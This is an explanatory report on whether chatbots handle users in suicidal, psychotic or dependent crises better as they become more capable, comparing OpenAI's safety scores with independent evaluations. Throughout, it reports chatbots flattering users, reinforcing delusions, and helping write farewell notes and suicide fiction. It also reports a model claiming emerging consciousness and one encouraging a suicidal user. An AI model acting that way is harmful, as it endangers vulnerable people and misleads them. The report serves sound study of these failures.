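# Do chatbot failures in user crises shrink or grow as models become more capable?

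## What is a crisis failure, and what does "more capable" mean here?

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. The most widely used, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. Their makers offer them as general assistants for tasks like email, homework and coding, but many people also confide in them, some while suicidal or losing touch with reality. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, more than 1.35 million people a week may express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, if OpenAI's percentages and user counts are right.

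Some of these conversations have gone badly. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a 16-year-old Californian whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life, and a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canadian national security. It is hard to establish whether the chatbot caused the harm in such cases. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026), the evidence on chatbots and psychosis still consists of media accounts, individual case reports and early observational data.

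A crisis failure is a chatbot response that increases the danger to a user who is suicidal, self-harming, psychotic or manic, or that misses a clear chance to reduce it. The definition depends on the reply rather than the outcome, so a reply can be a failure even if the user comes to no harm, and a user's death does not by itself mean the chatbot failed.

### Five kinds of failure

Assisting harm is the easiest kind of failure to recognise. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she does not want to live past the weekend, then asks it to improve a farewell letter to her sister. If it returns a warmer, better organised letter, it has helped her prepare, even though it has given her no dangerous information. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, which are programs that play a person in crisis. Axios'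 *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related fiction.

A reply can also fail by omission. A man writes that he sees no point in going on, and the chatbot answers that this sounds exhausting and asks how work has been. It doesn't ask whether he is thinking of suicide or mention a helpline or a friend. Crisis hotlines use a routine called "question, persuade, refer", in which the responder asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to accept help, and points them to it, as Saltz and Leibowicz describe in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026). They also warn that a chatbot that cuts off the conversation and gives a phone number may be abandoning the user. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) raises the same concern, because withdrawal may leave people feeling dismissed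 and discourage them from seeking help again. A test that counts every refusal as safe will therefore overrate a cautious model.

Delusion reinforcement means treating a user's delusional belief as true or adding to it. For example, a man who has barely slept for days might write that the number plates in his street spell out a message for him, and the chatbot offers to decode them. The failure can also be much milder in tone. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes he can drive around the clock. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might miss the danger or take the message for play, and could reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity.

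Fostering dependence takes longer. A student tells a chatbot that she has stopped seeing her friends because it understands her better, and it replies that it will always be there and is glad to be the one she trusts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses the term "emotional reliance" for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This becomes a crisis failure when the user is in danger and the chatbot's replies draw her further from the people who could help.

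NPR examined a death that raises this possibility. Sophie Rottenberg, aged 29, died by suicide in February 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT, which she had told to act as a therapist named Harry, in a log of nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT did recommend a crisis line, but her human therapist didn't know she was suicidal, and her mother believes she would have opened up to someone if she hadn't had the chatbot. Nobody can test that belief. Dependence is the hardest of these failures to count because every reply in such a log may look safe when read alone.

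A chatbot can also miss signs of danger because the user never states the danger. For example, a man writes for weeks that his family would be better off without him. One evening he asks for a checklist for rehoming his dog and handing over his accounts by Friday, and the chatbot writes it. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish explicit statements of suicidal thoughts from implicit signals, such as feeling like a burden or feeling cut off from other people. Implicit signals are hard for clinicians to judge too. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A chatbot that treated every implicit signal as an emergency would mostly raise false alarms.

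A single reply can both help and fail. Transluce found that models increasingly urge a user to seek support while supplying the harmful material in the same response. Researchers also use different categories, so a percentage from one scheme can't be compared directly with a percentage from another. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) scores 16 chatbot behaviours, taken from the 28 codes for users and chatbots in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Transluce measures 14 behaviours, and OpenAI sorts its tests into three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance.

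### How a chatbot learns to answer

To train a language model, software first has it predict the next word fragment in a text, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the right fragment more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, so it can extend a hopeless or paranoid monologue in the same vein.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves towards users. People rate or compare candidate replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make the kind people prefer more likely. Language models can also rate replies using written rules. For sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour and used them to teach the model. Clinicians also wrote ideal replies and rated the model's replies.

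The same process can teach a model sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them instead of what is true or good for them. Au Yeung and colleagues explain that this happens because human raters prefer answers that match their own beliefs, accurate or not. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it was sycophantic, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Most users can ignore a little flattery, but agreeing with someone who thinks that nobody would miss him is harmful in itself.

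A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before it answers. The context window is the text a model can take into account at once. It includes the earlier conversation, so a chatbot's previous replies influence its next one. Memory is a product feature that carries details from old conversations into new ones. Outside developers reach the models through an API, an interface without the consumer app. Most tests also use the API, so they miss what the app adds. OpenAI, for instance, blocks some replies with separate filtering software and uses routing, which automatically sends a sensitive message to a different model.

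Researchers score thousands of replies with an automated judge, a language model that grades each reply against a written rubric. Moore and colleagues gave theirs the reply and the conversation before it, and had it rate from 0 to 10 how well the reply matched a behaviour such as endorsing a delusion. Replies rated at or above a set cutoff counted as showing the behaviour, and a model's result was the share of its replies that did. The method agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566, which is only moderate. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than luck.) But the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another in just 71 to 77% of cases, so some of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about what a good reply is, which a better judge would not remove.

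### What "more capable" can mean

Capability means general skill at tasks. Studies of crisis failures rarely measure it directly. They usually use a stand-in, and the choice of stand-in can change whether failures appear to shrink or grow as models become more capable.

"More capable" can mean larger, with more parameters. Moore and colleagues compare the full GPT-5.4 with its smaller versions, mini and nano. Because all three belong to one generation, the comparison comes fairly close to isolating size, though OpenAI does not publish parameter counts and may well post-train the versions differently.

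Release date is easier to observe but harder to interpret, because a later model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and post-training all at once. It may also differ only in post-training. OpenAI compared the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the August version, and the change it described was in how the model responds to distress. If the failure rate fell between those versions, that would be little evidence of how greater general skill affects failures.

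The amount of reasoning before an answer can vary within a single model. GPT-5.4 has a setting for it, so a tester can run the same conversation on the same parameters with more or less reasoning. This is the cleanest of these comparisons because only the amount of reasoning changes, but that also makes it the narrowest.

Memory is a product feature that makes a chatbot more useful and more personal without changing the underlying model. Saltz and Leibowicz note that it can help personalise support but also sustain a delusion from one conversation to the next. A test that sends isolated conversations through the API will not detect this. People who find newer models safer and people who find larger or more personal ones no safer may therefore both be right.

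### Failure rate, severity and total harm

The failure rate is the share of crisis conversations, or of responses, that contain a crisis failure. It depends heavily on which conversations are counted. OpenAI picks test conversations that are highly likely to produce bad replies, and cautions that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Severity is how much harm a failure does. A reply that omits the helpline and a reply that polishes a farewell letter each count once in the failure rate, although few clinicians would consider them equally harmful. Average severity can also mislead, because it rises if training removes the mild failures first, even though no user is worse off.

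Total harm is the sum over all users. In simplified form:

total harm = crisis conversations × failure rate × average harm per failure

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that fails in 4% of a million crisis conversations produces 40,000 failures, and a successor that fails in 2% of three million produces 60,000. The failure rate has halved, but if the failures are equally severe, the total harm has grown by half. The formula leaves out the people a chatbot helps. It also suits dependence poorly, because that harm builds up over many conversations and doesn't divide neatly among them.

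### From GPT-4o to the models of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model later produced 89.5% of the chatbot messages in the logs from which Moore and colleagues built their test. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a companion app (a product that offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or character), over the death of her 14-year-old son. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, and on 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. The company deployed the GPT-5 update for users in distress on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). GPT-4o had returned to ChatGPT after some paying users asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model from the app on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day,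 but left it available through the API. GPT-6 Luna reached free users on 7 October 2026, and on 29 October OpenAI revised it to give shorter and less flattering replies, Infobae reported. In November OpenAI unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra, its most advanced model, after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra to strengthen safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.2 began to reach ordinary chats on paid plans on 23 November, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

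### The opposing claims

OpenAI says its models are getting better at handling user crises. In August 2025 it claimed that GPT-5 had cut "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Two months later it estimated that its October update fell short of desired behaviour 65 to 80% less often than before across several mental health areas. Transluce, an outside tester, found that leading models across the industry were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. OpenAI told Axios that Transluce's result showed "encouraging progress".

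Moore and colleagues deny that larger models, newer models or models that use reasoning reliably show this improvement. Au Yeung and colleagues also argue that safety does not emerge from scale, and that companies are making chatbots more human-like and more personal to deepen engagement. They say that this, combined with sycophancy, creates a loop in which the user shapes the model's replies and the replies shape the user's beliefs.

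Others think the failures are becoming harder to notice. In clinician-led tests, the Seattle company Mpathic found that the leading chatbots mostly avoid dangerous answers about suicide but struggle when risk shows up subtly or unfolds over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The advocacy group Common Sense Media extensively tested a current product, ChatGPT for Teens, and judged it an "unacceptable risk", according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026).

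## What do the developers' own figures show from one model to the next?

OpenAI has published crisis scores for most of its ChatGPT models since October 2025. All the figures below are OpenAI's and cover only its own models, so they cannot show whether its competitors are improving too.

### The October 2025 update

The series starts with the update to GPT-5 for users in distress. OpenAI mapped the kinds of harm it wanted to prevent, looked for them in tests and real conversations, and asked outside experts to check its definitions. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI also measured the model against its guides to good and bad replies, and counts any reply that does not fully comply as undesired. This category is wider than crisis failure, because a reply can fall short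 of a guideline without putting anyone in more danger.

OpenAI estimates that undesired replies in real conversations fell by 65 to 80% compared with the GPT-5 of 15 August. The fall was 65% both in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms and in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% in those about emotional reliance. OpenAI cautions that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a great deal.

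Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies to hard conversations found a smaller improvement, although they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies in mental health conversations (677 replies), 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm (630) and 42% fewer in those involving emotional reliance (507). OpenAI reports only these relative reductions, so readers cannot tell whether the clinicians rejected 5% or 40% of the new model's replies. Disagreement between raters may also have hidden part of the improvement. If raters mark some good replies as bad more or less at random, they add to both models' failure counts, which shrinks the relative difference.

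The largest gains were in scores given by an automated judge. In its addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI reports the share of replies that did not break its content policies. The last column below gives the estimate for real traffic.

| Test | GPT-5, 15 August | GPT-5, 3 October | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real traffic |
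|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | about 80% |
| Self-harm, intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% | 65% for suicide and self-harm together |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% | 65% for suicide and self-harm together |

Take the mental health row. If 27.3% of the August version's replies passed, 72.7% failed, and for the October version the failures come to 7.4%. The difference is 65.3 percentage points, and 65.3 divided by 72.7 is about 0.9, a fall of 90%. (That the difference in points resembles the 65% estimate for real traffic is a coincidence.)

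The same update removed 90% of failures on the test but only 65% in real use, probably mainly because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were getting wrong. Suppose an old model fails in 100 out of 1,000 crisis conversations, and a tester keeps those 100 as the test set. An update then fixes 90 of them but causes new failures in 25 of the 900 conversations that used to go well. The test leaves out those 25, so it shows failures dropping from 100 to 10, or by 90%. In real use they drop from 100 to 35, or by 65%.

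Chance adds to the effect because a language model's replies vary from one run to the next. A model that failed once in a conversation may pass on a second attempt even if nobody has changed it, so any model will tend to show some improvement on a set of past failures.

The two self-harm rows show the opposite pattern, with a smaller gain on the tests than in real traffic. These tests already existed when OpenAI released the August version, whereas it created the other two for the October update and ran them on the August version afterwards. The estimate for real traffic may also reflect more than the model's own improvement. OpenAI attributes the fall in bad replies about suicide and self-harm to the new model and "additional safeguards", and it had also begun routing some sensitive conversations to safer models. The 65% is therefore better read as a result for ChatGPT as a product than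 for the model alone.

Some of the October gains were also unstable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published sixteen days after the October addendum, gave new scores for the same two versions of GPT-5. The August version's pass rate on the emotional reliance test rose from the 50.7% reported earlier to 68.8%. On self-harm intent, both versions scored 89.3%, which erased the earlier reported improvement from 87.4% to 93.3%. The mental health gain remained, with the August version scoring 25.1% and the October version 94.4%.

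### Later models on the same kind of test

From GPT-5.1 on, the scores fall as well as rise. OpenAI sells most generations in two forms, Instant, which usually answers at once, and Thinking, a reasoning model. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October GPT-5 on two of the four crisis tests. OpenAI called both regressions slight, but failures rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on the mental health test and from 1.4% to 5.5% on the emotional reliance test. The test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from earlier models, so the new model has to avoid continuing that pattern. In early live trials, however, GPT-5.1 Instant looked slightbetter than its predecessor on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, though OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result.

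The October repair was narrow. GPT-5 Thinking passed 46.6% of the mental health test, while the updated Instant model passed 94.4%. GPT-5.1 Thinking reached 68.4%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). GPT-5.2 Instant rose to 99.5% on the same test, but its emotional reliance score fell slightly.

The best self-harm score for a Thinking model is GPT-5.4 Thinking's 98.7%, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). That was a statistically significant improvement on GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.5 Thinking then fell to 91.7%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), so it failed more than six times as often as GPT-5.4 Thinking (8.3% against 1.3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the next generation, recovered part of the loss. OpenAI says the GPT-5.6 series performs much like earlier Thinking models except on gore. That is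 fair for the group as a whole, but all three GPT-5.6 models scored below GPT-5.4 Thinking on self-harm.

The everyday models had more room to improve. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the versions released in ChatGPT in August, shows that GPT-5.5 Instant scored no better on self-harm than GPT-5.3 Instant. Two updates in May and June then raised its score by more than nine points, without a new generation of model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced it for paying users in August, was level with the June update.

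The table shows the percentage of final replies that were acceptable, with the models in each row ordered from oldest to newest. A down arrow marks a score lower than the previous model's.

| Source | Models | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Instant (August), GPT-5 Instant (October), GPT-5.1 Instant | intent: 89.3, 89.3, 90.9; instructions: 85.8, 94.3, 95.0 | 25.1, 94.4, 88.3↓ | 68.8, 98.6, 94.5↓ |
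| OpenAI, Nov 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.1 Thinking | intent: 95.9, 95.8↓; instructions: 97.9, 95.0↓ | 46.6, 68.4 | 81.2, 78.5↓ |
| OpenAI, Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.5, 93.8 | 88.3, 99.5 | 94.5, 93.8↓ |
| OpenAI, Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking | 93.7, 96.3 | 68.4, 91.5 | 78.5, 95.5 |
| OpenAI, Mar 2026 | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 Thinking | 92.8, 95.3, 98.7 | – | – |
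| OpenAI, July 2026 | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 Thinking, GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6, 96.1, 98.7, 91.7↓, 94.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant, its May update, its June update, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 84.6, 84.4↓, 87.5, 93.7, 93.4↓ | – | – |

Many of these falls are too small to mean much. The drop at GPT-5.5 Thinking is harder to dismiss because it is far larger than how much one model's score usually varies between cards. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 93.7%, 92.8% and 92.6% on self-harm in three successive cards, and GPT-5.2 Thinking stayed within a similar range.

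The figures don't show that size alone helps. In July the two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, passed 96.2% and 95.4% of the self-harm test, compared with 94.5% for Sol. These differences are small, so the three models are best treated as equal.

### Tests with simulated users

In early 2026 OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user talks with the model and adapts to its answers. The model's replies therefore help determine where the conversation goes, and the judge examines all of them. In the older tests, every model receives the same conversation and writes only the last reply.

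GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, was the first model to go through these tests before launch. OpenAI found it slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm. VentureBeat quotes the company acknowledging that this was true in both the fixed and the simulated conversations. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released the same month, improved in all three areas.

The clearest setback came in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on self-harm, down from 96.7% for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. The failure rate had tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI reports that the drop was statistically significant, but it released the model anyway, saying that live experiments had shown no increase in bad replies and that it would investigate the discrepancy.

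| Source | Models | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mar 2026 | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 Instant | 84.5, 92.0, 91.1↓ | 83.2, 100, 98.5↓ | 94.5, 95.2, 99.2 |
| OpenAI, Mar 2026 | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 Thinking | 90.4, 95.5, 97.7 | 75.3, 97.5, 98.5 | 85.7, 95.3, 98.5 |
| OpenAI, Aug 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant, its May update, its June update, GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 81.6, 83.9, 85.2, 96.7, 90.1↓ | 98.4, 99.6, 98.1↓, 99.1, 98.1↓ | 98.7, 96.5↓, 98.8, 98.9, 96.1↓ |

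The live experiments don't offer much reassurance. When OpenAI ran similar trials for GPT-5.1, it warned that the results have wide error bars because the trials are small and bad replies in sensitive situations are rare. A trial of that kind could easily miss a tripling in the rate of bad replies. On the other hand, the simulated users are deliberately adversarial, and the weakness found in those tests may seldom matter with real people.

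These scores also look better than they would if OpenAI scored whole conversations. OpenAI defines the score as the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Suppose each conversation contains ten replies and 9.9% of all replies fail. About 10% of conversations contain a failure if every reply in those conversations fails, and about 65% do if failures occur independently. The real figure depends on how the failures cluster, which the score does not measure.

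In August, OpenAI introduced separate tests with stricter standards for teenage users. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 98.7% of the self-harm cases and 92.1% of the emotional reliance cases, with no statistically significant change from the GPT-5.5 versions. It scored 80.8% on eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the June update.

### Which scores can be compared

Only scores in the same row are safe to compare. OpenAI rescores older models for each new card and warns against comparing the results with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and test conversations change. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 91.1% on simulated self-harm conversations in March and 81.6% in August. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% in August, which looks slightly worse than the older model's March score but is 8.5 points better than its score on the same August test.

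OpenAI has also changed its categories and test settings. It reported self-harm intent and self-harm instructions separately until November 2025 and merged them in December. For the August 2026 card, it ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, since most people use them that way, so those scores are weak evidence of how the same models do when they reason for longer.

The tests stop being informative when scores approach the maximum. GPT-5.2 Instant passed every simulated mental health conversation, so that test could not have shown an improvement in GPT-5.3 Instant. A fall from 100% to 98.5% may reflect a real decline or a couple of borderline replies. Harder tests make differences between models visible again, but their scores can't be compared with those from earlier tests.

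### Estimates for ordinary traffic

OpenAI also has a method that uses ordinary conversations instead of hand-picked hard cases. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations that were broadly typical of how people used GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that, out of every 100,000 replies of any kind, unacceptable replies on mental health would fall from 5.4 to 2.7, on self-harm from 3.6 to 2.7, and on emotional reliance from 16.2 to 9.6.

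These numbers are tiny because they are shares of all traffic, including requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, rather than of crisis conversations alone. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 50 in every 100,000 messages contained signs of suicidal thinking, so 2.7 bad replies per 100,000 might mean a failure in about one in twenty such exchanges. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different models, months and labelling methods.

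The method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health than GPT-5.5, a drop from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. It predicted no significant change in self-harm or emotional reliance. The evidence for the mental health gain is thin because OpenAI accepted a one in ten risk of a false alarm for each category and did not correct for testing several at once. With ten categories, it could expect one apparent change by chance. The method also replaces only the last reply, so it misses any difference in how the new model would have steered the conversation from the start.

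### GPT-6 Astra, and who marks the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations, and outperformed it in all six areas of the tests for teenagers. OpenAI also found significant gains on new test conversations about self-harm and violence, in which the user's intent emerges only from the conversation as a whole. Earlier models could miss such hidden signs of danger. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests, which is evidence that it did not become safer merely by refusing more often. The card's measure, the "safe completion rate", covers the model's actions as well as its replies, so Astra's scores cannot be added to the tables above.

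OpenAI writes the policies, selects the conversations, runs the judge and decides which results to publish. It also uses its guides to desired behaviour in both training and testing, so a model could get better at satisfying the guides without improving as much at helping people. The judge also makes mistakes. When OpenAI examined the GPT-5.2 models' failures on self-harm requests with images, it found that the judge had wrongly marked some replies as unsafe, which made the models look worse than they were. If the judge missed subtle harm, it would make the models look safer than they were, and staff who inspected only the failures would not see those mistakes.

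OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the regressions, which a company interested only in good publicity could have left out. But Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that the GPT-5.1 card gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond the category names. Without the conversations and the judge's instructions, outsiders can't repeat the tests or decide whether a passing reply was good.

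## Do independent tests find newer models safer?

Outside testers have mostly found newer models safer, with large improvements at OpenAI and some of its competitors, although models released within days of each other can still differ enormously. The broadest evidence comes from Transluce's evaluation of 77 model variants, published on 31 August 2026. The variants date from May 2024 to July 2026 and come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

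### How Transluce tested the models

Transluce worked with more than 30 clinical experts, from organisations including the American Psychological Association, Harvard Medical School and Crisis Text Line, to define and check the 14 behaviours it counted. Half of these have a well understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are exploratory. Transluce noticed them during the evaluation, and it is less clear how much harm they do.

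Transluce next created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users realistic. According to Axios, the two companies scanned their own users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations.

The simulated users then had more than 50,000 conversations with the models, totaling over a million messages, or about 20 per conversation. If Transluce spread the conversations evenly, each simulated user talked with each model about four times. Testers can't compare models this way with real chat logs, because no two people have the same conversation.

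Finally, automated judges scored the conversations for each behaviour, producing more than a million results. Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users in several ways, including human labelling, automated diagnostics and comparison with anonymised data about real traffic. It also released the transcripts, user profiles, rubrics and scores, so anyone who doubts a result can read the conversation behind it. Readers can't do that with OpenAI's system cards. But developers can now train their models on the same profiles and rubrics, so a good score on this test will mean less in future.

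### What improved

Transluce found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and did more to connect users with human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, while GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did so in 69 to 82%.

This matters because chatbots have tended to do worst with psychosis and mania. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes a separate *Nature Medicine* audit in which researchers ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. They found the most worrying behaviour with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and the least with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder.

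The improvement was not steady. Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 came out in 2025, about a year after GPT-4o, and were better at most tasks. They still reinforced delusions or mania in at least 69% of conversations, and the rate fell only in later models.

Transluce chose many of its simulated users for their difficulty, so these percentages don't estimate how often chatbots fail real users. They also can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, which count replies rather than whole conversations.

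The results for the older models are also somewhat uncertain. Their developers had removed them from the consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o with different safeguards and instructions, so people who confided in it there may have received better or worse replies than Transluce did. Transluce found the apps for current models no safer than the API, apart from banners offering crisis resources, but nobody can now make that comparison for GPT-4o as it ran in ChatGPT. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that testers rarely tried the apps when they still could.

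### Farewell notes and fiction

Many of the remaining failures occur when a user asks for something practical. Transluce found that recent models will still write fiction about suicide even when details suggest the story is about the user's own death. In the few cases where recent models helped someone prepare to die, the request also tended to look like an ordinary task, such as writing a farewell note to relatives. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models are poor at detecting the danger in such requests and help anyway. While she was working on the evaluation, a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react.

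It is harder to say what a model should do instead. A novelist may make much the same request as a person in danger, and a suicidal user may take a refusal as one more rejection. Transluce calls this a grey area, and clinical advice may not settle it. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the experts who evaluate chatbot replies rarely agree on what is safe. A model's score on suicide fiction therefore depends heavily on which replies Transluce chose to count as unsafe, unlike its score on openly endorsing suicide, which hardly anyone would defend.

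Even replies that combine a referral with harmful material are an improvement, since older systems more often supplied the material without expressing any concern. But because a reply can contain both, a rising rate of referrals is weak evidence of safety on its own.

### Developers, and Transluce's dealings with them

Results for the newest models ranged from 2 to 36%, so companies may differ considerably. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that the Chinese models performed worse overall, reinforcing delusional thinking more often and rarely directing users to human support.

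Transluce's evaluation is independent in that no developer ran it, but it relied on developers' help. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed legal agreements with Transluce and gave it privileged access so it could compare their apps with their APIs. Transluce has published a template of those agreements and a detailed disclosure that follows AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers can check the terms.

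The data from OpenAI and Anthropic may have slightly biased the comparison between companies, because the simulated users are probably more like people who talk to ChatGPT and Claude than people who talk to DeepSeek's models. But this can't easily explain the improvement within a single company, because the same simulated users talked to its old and new models.

The automated judges are a bigger worry for the trend. A judge that is equally lenient towards every model would understate all the failure rates, but newer models would still show an improvement. If newer models fail in subtler ways, however, a judge may miss more of their failures than of GPT-4o's, which would exaggerate the improvement. The best check is to have people score the replies.

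### One delusional conversation, five models

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) did this in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. The team, from the City University of New York and King's College London, posted its preprint on 15 April, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*.

In September 2025 one of the researchers held a long conversation with GPT-5 Instant in the ordinary ChatGPT app, playing a depressed, withdrawn man called Lee. Over 116 turns (about 22,000 words), Lee went from philosophical speculation to being convinced that he lived in a computer simulation and could edit it. GPT-5 went along with him, taking the name Anima, claiming an emerging consciousness and helping him keep a log of evidence.

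In December the team gave this transcript to five models through the API, presenting the chatbot's side as the model's own earlier replies. They then added one of 16 new messages from Lee and collected the reply. In one message Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, in another he wanted to cut off his family, and in a third he hinted at suicide. The team sent 12 of the messages three times each: with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116. They sent the other four only after the full conversation, because those made sense only there. This gave 40 replies per model.

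Raters with psychology training scored each reply from 0 to 3 on eight main behaviours, without knowing which model had written it. The four risky behaviours were accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it, and making misleading claims about the AI, such as that it was conscious. The four protective ones were challenging the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help and calming the situation. Averaging each group gave a risk score and a safety score. A single rater scored most of the replies, but three people rated 40 of them and agreed well (an intraclass correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

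| Model | Release date | Risk (0–3, lower is better) | Safety (0–3, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 December 2025 | 0.12 | 2.35 |

OpenAI's risk score fell by more than 90% between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Instant. When asked to write to Lee's family explaining the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined to present it as fact and drafted a letter in which Lee said he was frightened and needed support. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, GPT-4o had told him that the two of them were on the right track.

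The comparison may understate the improvement, because Nicholls and colleagues used the original GPT-4o of May 2024 rather than the more flattering version that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The timing also fits OpenAI's own figures, since the GPT-5 that helped to build Lee's delusion in September predated the October update, when OpenAI's mental health scores jumped. One steered conversation can only illustrate the difference, but this evidence came from outside OpenAI and from the app that people used.

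Release date explains little of the rest. Gemini 3 Pro came out 18 months after GPT-4o and only six days before Claude Opus 4.5, yet its scores were not significantly different from GPT-4o's. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst scores of all. When Lee hinted at suicide, it encouraged him, and it did so again in four of five repeat tests. Gemini and Grok were also the two models run with reasoning switched on, although Grok's reasoning was only a few sentences long.

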